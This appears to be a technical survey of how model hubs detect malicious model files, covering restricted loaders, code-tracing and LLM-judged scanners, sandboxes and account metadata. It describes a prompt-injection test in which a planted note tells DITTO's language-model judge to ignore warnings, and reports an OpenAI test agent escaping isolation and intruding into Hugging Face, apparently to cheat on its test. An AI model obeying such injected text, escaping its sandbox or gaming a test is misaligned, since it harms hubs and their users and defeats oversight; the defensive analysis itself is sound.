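Software can also apply a list of permitted names while a model loads, as PyTorch's restricted loader does. The loader blocks any import that isn't on the list before the file can use it, whereas a user can ignore a scanner's alert and load the file anyway. A false positive from the loader therefore stops the user from opening a harmless model.

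According to PyTorch's documentation, the loader permits only what is needed to rebuild plain tensors and some basic types. In PyTorch 2.13.0, its allowlist consists mostly of number formats, tensor types and functions that rebuild tensors. It does not include `getattr`.

This is enough for a model saved as a table of weights, but some developers save the whole model as a Python object. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki warned that such files would now fail to load and that users would have to approve NumPy arrays and various other objects themselves.

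In the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, for example, the loader refused a model because it imported a NumPy function that rebuilds arrays. The error message listed two solutions, turning the restriction off or adding the function to the permitted list, with a warning to use them only if the user trusted the source. The message identifies the import but not whether the file is malicious. A user who often sees this error with harmless models may well turn the restriction off when a model is harmful.

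Kellas and colleagues tested this loader on their 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. It blocked all the malicious ones but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones, or 62.3%. It loaded every harmless model from 12 of the 16 libraries in the test and none from the other four: YOLOv5, YOLOv11, the language library flair and the audio library PyAnnote.

The result is worse than in the team's wider survey, where only 15% of popular pickle-only repositories contained a model that the loader would refuse. The selection of models probably explains the difference, since YOLOv11 alone accounted for 51 of the 252 in the test.

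### PickleBall's separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to open more of these models without permitting everything. Their idea was that a library's own source code shows which imports its models need. PickleBall produces a list for each library in four steps:

1. It starts with the class that the library uses for its models.
2. If the class has its own instructions for saving itself, PickleBall permits the function that those instructions name, and adds the types of the function's arguments to a queue.
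3. If not, PickleBall permits the class itself, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. It repeats this for every class in the queue until none are left.

PickleBall produces two lists, one of things a file may import and a much shorter one of things it may call. For YOLOv11, it permits 1,816 imports but only 61 calls. The difference matters because a file can often do little harm with a function it can import but not call.

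PickleBall also replaces any import missing from the list with an empty placeholder, and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Many models contain leftover training information that isn't needed to run them, so they still work with the placeholders. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, while PyTorch's loader loaded none.

PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%) and blocked all 84 in the malicious set. The team counted a harmless model as loaded only if it gave the same output as it did without PickleBall. If the mislabelled sentiment model is counted as harmless, PickleBall blocked all 83 malicious models and refused one more harmless model. The same correction applies to PyTorch's loader.

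YOLO models accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 original failures. Many of these occurred because a model's name for a component didn't match the one on the list, such as `models.common.Conv` instead of `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. PickleBall also failed on two speech models that PyTorch's loader could open, because the models loaded another pickle file after they started running.

PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to produce a list, and needs to produce a new one only when the library changes. Loading a model then takes a median of 1.75% longer. The main practical problem is that PickleBall needs the model's library to be identified in advance and its source code to be available. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) also points to this reliance on separate work for each library. Five of the 16 libraries needed manual code edits before PickleBall could analyse them. A person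 who has chosen a model usually knows its library from the documentation, but a hub that receives thousands of unfamiliar uploads a day would have to identify the library for each one.

### Attacks that use only permitted names

Neither loader missed an attack in these tests, but all the attacks relied on functions that a model does not need. An attacker who knows the list of permitted functions could try to do harm with those alone, by combining them or giving them unexpected arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on either loader and left open whether one was possible.

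Attackers can also exploit a flaw in the loader, and PyTorch has since had one. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, a specially made model file could corrupt memory even with the restricted loader on, and might then run the attacker's code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, but anyone with an older version is still exposed. The PickleBall project page by Kellas and colleagues gives the same results as the 2025 paper.

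## Scanners that judge what the code would do

The name of a function such as `getattr` does not show how a file uses it. To find out, a scanner can read the code, simulate the loading process step by step, or load the file on an isolated machine.

### Following data through recovered code

MalHug, the scanner that Zhao and colleagues ran over Hugging Face in 2024, reads the code. A model file rarely contains its code in readable form, so MalHug first has to recover it. For a PyTorch file, it does this in four steps:

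1. It opens the archive and takes out the pickle, usually a file called `data.pkl`.
2. It lists the pickle's instructions and looks for risky ones, such as those that import or call something.
3. If it finds any, it has Fickling translate the pickle into a structured form of Python code. (Fickling can do this as well as check names.)
4. It searches the translation for function calls and extracts the values they receive.

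In `gpt2-elite`, the MustEr model that used `runpy`, one of these values was a Python script stored in the pickle as ordinary text. MalHug then analyses that script.

Keras models need different treatment because their Lambda layers can apply any Python function the developer chooses, and the older file format stores this function in the compiled form that Python runs. MalHug adds the usual header of a compiled Python file so that a standard decompiler can turn the function back into source code. For TensorFlow, another framework, MalHug only reports operations that read or write files. The team reasoned that these operations cannot run system commands directly, and accepted some false alerts.

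The next stage, taint analysis, traces how values move through the code. The team chose a set of sources, which are functions that supply sensitive data, and a set of sinks, which are functions that could do harm with it. MalHug looks for a path from a source to a sink. For data theft, one source is `os.environ`, which holds a computer's environment settings and often includes access keys, and one sink is `requests.get`, which contacts a web server. Plenty of harmless code uses one or the other, but if a value from `os.environ` ends up in a call to `requests.get`, the code is probably sending the user's settings to someone else.

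This analysis reveals little about attacks that run shell commands, because it follows Python functions and treats a shell command as text. Zhao and colleagues found one such attack in the loading script of a dataset called `stan_small`, a Python file that prepares the dataset for use. The script ran shell commands that collected details of the system and its running processes and sent them to an outside server. Because of this limitation, MalHug also compares the code with YARA rules, which describe patterns typical of malware, such as known reverse-shell commands.

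### What MalHug found at Ant Group

MalHug ran for more than three months on a private copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The copy contained 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totaling 179.4 terabytes. The team identified 91 malicious models, of which 76 were pickle files and 15 Keras models with harmful Lambda layers. It also found nine malicious scripts among the 6,578 datasets that included a script. One of the nine closed the user's Chrome browser, decrypted the saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a server.

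The Keras results suggest that reading the code is worth the effort. MalHug counted 72 Lambda layers, but only 15 models contained malicious ones. Unless those models had several malicious layers each, most of the 72 were harmless, and a scanner that flagged every Lambda layer would usually have been wrong.

Nobody knows how many malicious models MalHug missed, because it was tested on the hub itself and not on a labelled test set. The 91 malicious models it found could be nearly all of those on the hub or a small fraction. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because the paper reports how many models reviewers confirmed as malicious but not how many alerts they dismissed. The paper compares MalHug with other scanners on features, such as supported file formats, but not on errors.

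MalHug likely misses some attacks because it traces data only in files that an earlier filter has found suspicious. The filter uses Fickling, ModelScan and a list of unsafe functions, so an attack that calls an unlisted function may never reach the tracing stage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. They had not seen model code disguised to defeat analysis, but they expected that attackers might try it, as they have in software packages.

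### JFrog's figure of 96%

JFrog's scanner on Hugging Face also extracts and decompiles any code it finds before judging it. It rewrites the evidence in a standard form and drops alerts about functions that the model uses harmlessly. It can therefore clear a YOLO model and flag a file that has no obviously dangerous import. The model `zpbrent/transfo-xl`, which the hub had marked as safe, used a little-known function from the Transformers library to download and load a second model that contained the attack.

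In March 2025, JFrog announced that its method "eliminates 96% of current false positives" from the scanners on Hugging Face. As evidence, the announcement reports that JFrog examined all the models that the hub labelled "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of these labels to be wrong. That figure is the share of alerts that were false, and it doesn't measure how many false alerts JFrog's own scanner would remove.

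JFrog's analysis estimates how many "unsafe" labels are false alerts, but it doesn't show how many of those alerts JFrog's scanner removes. If 1,000 models are labeled "unsafe", at least 960 of them are harmless according to the analysis. A scanner that removed 96% of those 960 false alerts would clear about 922 models and still flag 38, but the analysis would be equally true if the scanner cleared all 960 or only half of them.

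The figure is also a vendor's claim about its own product. JFrog decided which labels were wrong, and if it used its own scanner, its judgments were bound to match the scanner's results. Still, the 21 harmless files that Qin and colleagues found labeled "unsafe" make it plausible that most of the labels JFrog rejected were wrong.

### DITTO imitates loading without running the file

Qin and colleagues designed DITTO to work through a pickle file in the order Python would, but without carrying out the dangerous steps.

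DITTO first gives the file to the normal loader, such as PyTorch's `torch.load`, which unpacks it as it would on a user's computer. DITTO takes over just before the loader starts on the pickle instructions, so it reads the same instructions that would run on the user's machine. It finished scanning all seven attack files whose packaging had defeated the three older scanners.

This works only if DITTO uses the right loader. By default, it selects one based on the file's extension, so it may miss a pickle file with an unusual extension, such as `.model`. The team assumes that users know how to load the model they have chosen and can specify the loader. A hub that scans strangers' uploads often won't have that information.

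DITTO carries out routine instructions, such as putting text on the stack, normally. If the file imports something not on the permitted list of PyTorch's restricted loader, DITTO creates a placeholder instead of fetching the real function. If the file later calls that function, DITTO records the call and its arguments and creates another placeholder for the result, linked to the first. No function runs, but the chain of placeholders shows what would have happened. An import that isn't on the list does not cause an alert by itself.

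This also works for the two attacks that import `os.system` by number through the `copyreg` table. DITTO keeps the change to the table together with the import that depends on it, so the link to `os.system` stays visible.

The full record is usually too long to be useful. In the team's tests it averaged 2,995 steps, or about 255,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The longest had 11.1 million tokens. DITTO shortens the record by working backwards from the steps that could do harm. It keeps those steps and every earlier step that supplied a value to them, then repeats the search from the earlier steps until it finds no more. It removes the remaining steps as routine, which reduces the average record to 404 steps and about 28,000 tokens.

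The paper follows one malicious file, `pytorch_model.bin`, from a repository called `bsidesSF-gordon-ramsey`:

1. The file imports `eval`. DITTO creates a placeholder, `Var_4`, without fetching the function.
2. The file calls `eval` on a piece of text that the attacker wrote. DITTO records the text and the link to `Var_4` but does not run anything.
3. By the end of the file, DITTO has recorded 258 steps, which take up 42 kilobytes.
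4. Working backwards from the call, DITTO keeps only two steps, the import of `eval` and its use. They take up 8 kilobytes.
5. A language model reads the two steps and classifies the file as "likely malicious".

The language model has to fill in a form. For each suspicious function, it describes how the file uses that function and rates the intention as benign, malicious or uncertain. It then gives an overall verdict with reasons. A person who doubts the verdict can check these reasons against the recorded steps, which do not depend on the language model.

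### How accurate DITTO was

DITTO finished every scan on the same 959 harmless and 92 malicious models used to test the older scanners. Its false-negative rate was 0%, and its false-positive rate averaged 0.7% over three runs.

The table compares the default version with one that skips the shortening step and two that use other language models. F1 combines precision with the share of malicious files caught, and a perfect scanner scores 1. ModelScan, the best of the older scanners, scored 0.776.

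| Version of DITTO | Scans completed | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | F1 | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (default) | 100% | 0 | 7 | 0.966 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek, full record | 99.2% | 0 | 50 | 0.785 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 24 | 3 | 0.830 | 1.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.1 |

The paper's summaries list the first two F1 scores as 0.996 and 0.759, but the error counts fit the values in the table.

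Shortening the record was meant to save time and keep the text within the length a language model can process, but it also prevented 43 false alerts. Routine steps in the record apparently lead the model to raise false alerts as well as slowing it down.

DITTO takes 4.2 seconds per model on average, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners. The language model takes up almost all of this time, since recording the steps takes only 0.17 seconds. The delay should be acceptable for a hub, since scanning 10,000 pickle files one after another would take less than 12 hours.

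The three runs produced 20 false alerts in total, and the team read all of them. In 13 cases, the record did not contain enough information to show that the file was harmless. For example, one file rebuilt an ordinary NumPy array, but the language model flagged it as dangerous because some of the array's details were missing.

In the other seven cases, the language model's verdict contradicted its explanation. Its output correctly described an NVIDIA model as rebuilding a standard object and doing nothing harmful, but labeled it "likely malicious". A second check that compares the explanation with the verdict might remove many of these alerts with little extra computation, though the team did not try one.

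The 0% false-negative rate is less certain than the 0.7% false-positive rate because it comes from far fewer files. Even if the 92 malicious files were a random sample of all attacks, a scanner that misses 3% of attacks would have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. The sample is also not random. Most of the files were included because earlier studies had already found them, so few of the attacks escape every existing tool. The main exceptions are the nine attacks that the team built, and these exploit the same weaknesses that DITTO's design addresses.

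### Can a language model be trusted as a judge?

In the tests, changing the language model changed the results even though the instructions and recorded steps stayed the same. Gemini made no errors, while GPT-4.1-nano passed 24 malicious files, most of them harmless demonstrations. A hub should repeat a labelled test whenever it changes the language model, or the provider updates the model under the same name, to check that its verdicts still follow one definition of malice.

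VirusTotal has used language models in a similar way on a larger scale, but to analyze programs for Apple devices rather than AI models. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes a one-day test of Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model analysis. Like DITTO, Code Insight uses only part of each program. It extracts the most informative parts, such as imports, text and summaries of selected functions, and sends them to Google's Gemini in a single request.

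On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal received 9,981 Apple programs that had not been submitted before. Code Insight flagged 164 as malicious, while more than 70 antivirus products flagged 67 between them. Manual review showed that 30 of those 67 were false positives from Microsoft's product, which Microsoft then corrected. Code Insight also caught a data-stealing program that downloaded a second piece of malware and that no antivirus product flagged that day.

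Quintero and colleagues put the number of programs that only Code Insight flagged at nearly 100. Their other figures imply that it was at least 130, because Code Insight had cleared at least 33 of the 67 programs that antivirus products flagged. Many of these extra alerts were for adware, game cheats or tools that generate licence keys for pirated software, rather than malware, and one was for a harmless part of a programming tool. Code Insight correctly described what that part did but wrongly flagged it, because it had no information about the part's purpose. The test gives no overall error rate, since nobody checked the thousands of programs that neither method flagged.

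These results support using a language model for an initial sorting of files. But the test files were probably not written to deceive a language model, and attackers will adapt if hubs start to rely on one.

### Instructions hidden in the file

DITTO shows text from the file to the language model, because a call's arguments are often the best evidence of what the call would do. An attacker can put anything in that text, including instructions to the language model, which is known as prompt injection.

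In one test, Qin and colleagues placed an attack among more than 800 recorded steps from a harmless model. Before the call to `os.system`, they added a note that the following operations were part of PyTorch's normal start-up and that the reader should ignore all warnings. DITTO still identified the attack, and its explanation mentioned a shell command hidden behind a deceptive comment.

This is weak evidence that DITTO can resist such attacks, because the note was crude and the team reports no attempt to improve it after it failed. DITTO's code and default language model are public, so a real attacker could run the scanner on their own computer, change the wording after every failure, and upload the file only once it passes. The team acknowledges that more sophisticated attacks, written for a particular language model, may succeed.

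It also argues, correctly, that a person can check the recorded steps, which hidden instructions cannot change. This helps only if someone does check them. In a triage system, people mostly read the files that the scanner has flagged, and a file that tricks the language model into judging it safe would not be flagged. A hub could reduce this risk with a fixed rule that sends any file that calls a function such as `os.system` to a person, regardless of the language model's verdict. DITTO's records already contain the information needed for such a rule.

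An attacker might also build a file whose record is too long for the language model to read, which would leave the hub with an unfinished scan. Even after shortening, the longest record in the tests had about 196,000 tokens, and the team warns that records of very large models could exceed the language model's limit.

A language model's safety restrictions can also leave scans unfinished. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when the company tried to analyse a July 2026 break-in to its systems with leading commercial models, the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and the attacker's data in-house. All three of DITTO's language models completed every scan, but most of its test attacks were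 short and well known, and a provider can tighten its restrictions at any time.

### Loading the model in a sandbox

A scanner can avoid much of this interpretation by loading the model in a sandbox and watching what happens. If the file starts a program or contacts a server, the sandbox can record it, however well the attacker has disguised the code. An import by number through `copyreg`, for example, doesn't hide the command from the sandbox, because the file still has to run it.

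Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, took this approach with ModelTracer, which loads a model and examines a trace of the operations that ran. They count a model as malicious if it does something dangerous without the user's knowledge, such as opening a network connection or running a command. By this definition, a demonstration that opens the calculator is malicious. They reported 14 malicious models among 12,793.

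The sandbox has to download and load whole models, which takes a lot of bandwidth and memory. Casey and colleagues had information on 555,755 Hugging Face repositories but studied only the 4,023 most downloaded, because analysing them all would have meant downloading too many large files. They give a margin of error of 2%, but this is valid only for a random sample, and the most popular repositories are unlikely to be typical of new uploads from unknown accounts. Downloading is less of a problem for a hub, which already has the files, but it still needs the right version of each library and enough memory for each model. One file in DITTO's test set was 31.7 gigabytes.

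Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because it loads a possibly malicious file before analysing it, which makes it unsafe to run on one's own computer. This is a good reason for users to avoid it, but it matters less for a hub that can provide disposable machines. The team itself used a sandbox to confirm that the mislabelled sentiment model was harmless. Checking doubtful files in this way may be the best use of a sandbox, since a reviewer with only a few of them can spend several minutes on each.

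### Malware that stays quiet

A sandbox shows what a file did in one run on one machine. The file may behave differently elsewhere, either by accident or because the attacker designed it to avoid detection.

One of the star23 models that Zhao and colleagues examined, `baller10`, checks which operating system it is running on. It opens a connection through PowerShell on Windows and through a Unix shell on other systems. A Linux sandbox would catch this model because the attack also works on Linux. If the model had contained only the Windows branch, the same sandbox would have recorded a normal load. Analyzing the code without running it would reveal the attack in either case, because the analysis covers both branches.

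Malicious code can also wait a few hours before it runs, or check whether the machine has a graphics processor, a browser history or other signs of a real user. JFrog notes that some formats let attackers set code to run only when the model makes a prediction, so a sandbox that only loads the model would never trigger it. Casey and colleagues describe a related trick for ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, in which a command in the model's metadata does nothing until a separate script reads and runs it. If the attacker includes that script in the repository, a sandbox has to run the script as well as load the model to detect the attack.

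Sandbox operators can make it harder for malicious code to stay hidden by using several operating systems, moving the clock forward, and giving each model a few sample inputs. Each measure adds to the cost, and none covers every condition an attacker could think of. A person should look at any model that opens a connection to an unknown server while loading, but a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the sandbox may not have met the condition that triggers the malicious code.

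Network access is another difficulty. The attack in `transfo-xl` is in a second model that the first one downloads. If the sandbox had no internet connection, it would record only a failed download. That would still be useful, since few models have a good reason to download another one during loading, but it would not show what the second model does. An internet connection could let the sandbox record the whole attack, but it could also let the malware reach other computers.

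### Why scanning machines need isolation

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with an uploaded dataset. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the models got out. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the attacking agent was probably trying to cheat on its test, having inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

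Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload. The agent used this service in two ways:

- HDF5, a file format for large amounts of data, allows one file to refer to data stored in another. The agent used this feature to read files on the machine that processed its dataset, known as a worker. These included passwords, access tokens and the worker's own source code.
- The agent put a template in the dataset's settings. When the worker processed the template, it ran the agent's code.

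From this worker, the agent gained control of the underlying machine, collected more passwords and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test, and the company found no evidence that the agent had altered any public models. An attacker with other aims might have done far more damage with the same access.

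A malware scanner has the same exposure as the worker, which was not itself a scanner. It automatically opens files from anyone with an account, and an attacker can upload as many as they like until one works. The danger is easier to overlook in a static scan than in a sandbox run, where the operators expect hostile code.

The HDF5 attack only required the file to be read, not any code from the dataset to be run. Older Keras models use the same format, and MalHug opens them to look for Lambda layers. DITTO avoids dangerous pickle instructions, but it relies on the normal loaders to unpack each file, and PyTorch's loader has had a flaw that could let a specially made file run code. Neither scanner is known to be vulnerable to these attacks, but both have to interpret complicated file formats, and a bug in the software they use to do this could let attackers compromise the scanner.

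A scanning machine should hold no passwords or tokens that work elsewhere and have no connection to the hub's internal systems. The hub should erase the machine after each file, so that one upload cannot affect the scan of the next. These precautions limit what an attacker gains by taking over the machine, even if the flaw they used is unknown.

The scanning machine still has to send its results somewhere, and that channel needs protection too. During the intrusion, the agent retrieved the output of its commands through Hugging Face's own interface and through datasets it controlled. An attacker who controls the scanning machine can also write its report and, in the worst case, mark a malicious model as clean. The report should therefore have a fixed form, and the system that receives it should treat its contents as untrusted.

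After the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the two routes the agent had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and tokens, and tightened controls on its internal systems.

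## Clues from the account, the name and the upload history

Scanners examine the contents of uploaded files. A hub also has records of which account published an upload, when and under what name, and what else the account has done. It can use these records to estimate the chance that the upload is malicious without reading any code. The estimate can't establish what a file does, but it doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it may help where code scanners find nothing.

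### Why each clue carries information

A clue is useful only if it is more common among malicious uploads than among harmless ones. A new account is a useful clue because hubs remove accounts that spread malware, so attackers have to keep opening new ones. Renaming an account lets its owner drop a name that other users have reported, although companies also rename their accounts for ordinary reasons.

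A name similar to a famous model's attracts people searching for that model. Full names on Hugging Face have two parts, the account and the model, as in `google-bert/bert-base-uncased`. An imitator can therefore copy the model's name exactly and change only the account. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `facebook-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf`, which imitates a model from Meta's real account, `meta-llama`. A check that counts changed letters would treat the two account names as quite different.

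Checks for lookalike names come from software registries, where a name one letter away from a popular one is a warning sign. Model names often differ by only a character or two for legitimate reasons, such as when a developer releases the same model in several sizes. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) therefore predicts that checks designed for software packages will miss some imitations of models.

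A copied description makes an imitation more convincing, but people who convert a famous model to another format often copy its description too. Changes to the description can therefore be more informative than the copying. According to HiddenLayer, the description in the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 differed from the original in one place, where it told visitors to run a script.

A hub can see from the list of files that a model's weights are missing, but this is a strong clue only if the upload also includes code that runs when the model is loaded.

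Bursts of similar repositories suggest automation. An attacker who expects removals can publish many copies so that some survive. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports an extreme case from December, in which thousands of fake pages led visitors to a password-stealing program. But honest users also publish series of near-identical repositories, such as one model in a dozen compressed versions. Identical code from apparently unconnected accounts is harder to explain innocently.

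Attackers buy or automate likes and downloads to make a repository look trustworthy and move it up the hub's rankings. Downloads include automated requests from programs, while a like requires a logged-in user to click a button. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.36 between the two counts on Hugging Face, where 1 would mean that they rank models identically. A model with many downloads and few likes is therefore not especially unusual. The accounts that liked a model and the speed at which the likes arrived are more useful clues.

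Likes are a better sign of real use than downloads, which gives attackers a reason to fake them. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) compared both counts with the number of Spaces, the hub's demo apps, that used each model. The correlation was 0.66 for likes and 0.29 for downloads.

A link to a known malicious account, such as shared code or the same server address, is probably the most specific clue, but it works only after someone has identified that account as malicious.

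### Turning clues into a probability

The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, the share of malicious uploads that have the clue divided by the share of harmless uploads that have it. *A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages* (2024) reports that on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, about 87% of the harmless packages listed a valid email address for the author, compared with 46% of the malicious ones. An address was therefore missing or invalid for 13% of harmless packages and 54% of malicious ones, a ratio of about 4.2. A valid address has a ratio of 0.53 (46 divided by 87), so it roughly halves the odds that a package is malicious.

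To combine clues, we start with the odds before looking at any of them and multiply by each ratio in turn. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a hub receives one malicious upload for every 1,000 harmless ones, and an upload has these three clues:

| Clue | Share of malicious uploads | Share of harmless uploads | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account less than a week old | 60% | 10% | 6 |
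| Description copied from a famous model | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| First upload from the account | 72% | 12% | 6 |

1. The odds start at 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.1%.
2. The new account multiplies them by 6, giving 6 to 1,000, or 0.6%.
3. The copied description multiplies them by 10, giving 60 to 1,000, or 5.7%.
4. The lack of earlier uploads multiplies them by 6, giving 360 to 1,000, or 26%.

The last step is wrong because multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent among malicious uploads and among harmless ones. An account that opened this week has had little time to publish anything. Suppose that 90% of uploads from new accounts are the account's first, whether the uploads are malicious or harmless. For a new account, the third clue then has a ratio of 90 to 90, or 1, and doesn't change the probability. If copied descriptions are unrelated to the other two clues, the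 correct probability is still 5.7%.

The error comes mostly from undercounting honest newcomers. Multiplying all three shares gives 600 uploads with all three clues in every million harmless uploads, but the actual number in this example is 4,500. A hub that relied on the 26% estimate would expect about one in four uploads with all three clues to be malicious, when the actual share is about one in 18.

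One way to avoid counting overlapping clues twice is to merge them, here by treating the new account and the first upload as one clue. Another is to fit the weights of all the clues together on labelled examples with a method such as logistic regression, which gives less weight to clues that repeat each other. Fitting the weights requires many confirmed malicious models, and there are few. MalHug found only 91 among more than 700,000 models.

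Many risk scores are weighted sums, in which each clue adds points. This is the same calculation as above if the points are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Jiang and colleagues used a weighted sum in ConfuGuard, their detector of imitated names, and tried setting the weights both by hand and by regression.

### Results from software packages

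ConfuGuard covers six registries, including Hugging Face, PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It works in four steps:

1. It collects names that an attacker might want to imitate. For Hugging Face, these are models with at least 1,000 downloads in the counting period.
2. It compares less popular names with that list. It looks for spelling differences of one or two characters, and for similar meaning according to a language model trained on package names.
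3. It takes the two closest matches and applies rules about the rest of the public record. These cover whether the two projects share a maintainer, whether their purposes differ and whether the documentation is complete.
4. It adds up the results to give a risk score.

The third step is needed because checking names alone produces far too many alerts. An earlier detector had flagged 640,482 packages in which security analysis found no malware. Jiang and colleagues took a random sample of these and could still examine 601. They judged 464 to be harmless and suspected that the other 137 were meant to receive malware later.

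ConfuGuard's name comparison found 99% of 1,239 known attacks on software packages, and its rules reduced false positives from 77% to 13%. The test packages either had suspicious names or had already come to the analysts' attention, so the 13% is not the share of ordinary uploads that ConfuGuard would flag. In its first three months of commercial use, ConfuGuard led analysts to 301 confirmed attacks.

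Some of the rules are also unsuitable for sorting new uploads. One counts a package as legitimate if its owner updated it in the last 30 days, which is true of every package uploaded today. Others conflict over copied documentation, which counts as a sign of a harmless copy under one rule and of deliberate imitation under another.

*Malicious Package Detection using Metadata Information* (2024) describes MeMPtec, a classifier for npm that uses only metadata, the descriptive information published with a package. MeMPtec separates features that are easy to manipulate from those that are difficult. *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) compared harmless and malicious packages and found that the malicious ones had shorter descriptions, fewer authors, fewer dependencies and more missing web addresses. But it advises against relying heavily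 on these features, because attackers can change them as soon as they learn they are being checked.

A classifier can also give a legitimate package a high probability of being fake. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested one on package names that coding models had suggested. Half of the 179 names it flagged as invented did exist on PyPI, but were flagged because their metadata scored as suspicious. Some may have been imitations, but others had ordinary explanations. For example, `taskgraph`, a Mozilla project, received a 56% probability of being fake.

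Nobody appears to have published error rates for a metadata classifier trained and tested on malicious AI models. ConfuGuard comes closest because its name search found impersonations on Hugging Face that earlier methods missed, but the 99% result is for software packages. Results for packages may not carry over to models. The PyPI study took the author's email address from a file that model repositories don't have, and *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) left metadata out of a detector for npm and PyPI because the two registries record different information.

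Commercial products already include such clues. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) introduces a scanner from the security company Socket that checks models for hostile code and imitated names and gives each model several scores. The announcement includes no error rates. Its two examples of dangerous models both received full marks for quality and maintenance but zero for supply-chain safety and zero overall, so the overall score is not a simple average. This is sensible, because a well-kept page shouldn't make up for hostile code.

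### Three attacks from 2026

The table shows which clues appeared in three attacks on Hugging Face users. "Not reported" means that the published reports don't mention the clue, which may still have been present.

| Clue | Fake OpenAI repository (May) | Imitation Qwen2 models (September–October) | AI agent's models (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
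| Renamed account | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Name taken from a famous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copied description | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| No weights | Not reported | In the most popular repository | In the second model |
| Related repositories | Six on another account | 31 on seven accounts | 13 on one account in a day |
| Suspicious likes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

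The fake OpenAI repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, reached first place on the hub's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers both counts almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fit neither pattern. Many honest users also have digits in their names, so one such like is weak evidence, but real users would be unlikely to produce 657 of 667 likes from accounts that fit two patterns. A score should count this as one strong clue, not 657 separate ones, because one person probably controlled the accounts.

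The likes came too late to inform a decision at upload. The copied name and description were available immediately, but a name check could still have missed the repository. `Open-OSS` and `openai` share only their first four letters, so ConfuGuard would have needed its comparison of meaning to connect them.

The fake OpenAI repository was also linked to earlier malware. Some of the accounts that liked it followed a user called `anthfu`, who on 24 April had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical malicious script that fetched its instructions from the same web address. If someone had already identified those six repositories as malicious, the shared address could have exposed the fake OpenAI repository as soon as it appeared. But HiddenLayer described them only after it found the fake OpenAI repository, 13 days after the `anthfu` uploads.

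The imitation Qwen2 models borrowed the name of Alibaba's popular family of language models and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. Antipov, citing the security company Pluto Security, reports that the most popular imitation, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. If the user had allowed custom code, a script in the model installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect the script.

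A rule that requires review of any repository with loading code but no weights would have caught this model on the day of upload. ConfuGuard's name search would probably have missed it, because Jiang and colleagues excluded cases in which both the account and the model name differ from the original. They thought such names were unlikely to confuse anyone and had seen no such attacks. `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny` and both of the AI agent's models fall into this excluded group. The attacker doesn't need users to mistake these names for the official ones, since adapted versions of famous models from unknown accounts are normal on the hub. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, but the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

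Pluto Security found the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, a copy of `qwen2-tiny` was still available from another account. A hub could find such copies by comparing new uploads with repositories it has already removed, without judging the account.

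The AI agent left the most clues in its account history. ThreatRoundup identifies it as ARTEX, an offensive security agent running on GPT-5.4. On 24 November, it published its first model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, from a new account, `hfusr5488184`. Fourteen seconds later, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's keys to the hub. The account then created nine malformed repositories, `toktest1` to `toktest9`, apparently to test how a loading tool would respond. Later that day, it published the second model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, under the name `akashdutta1030`.

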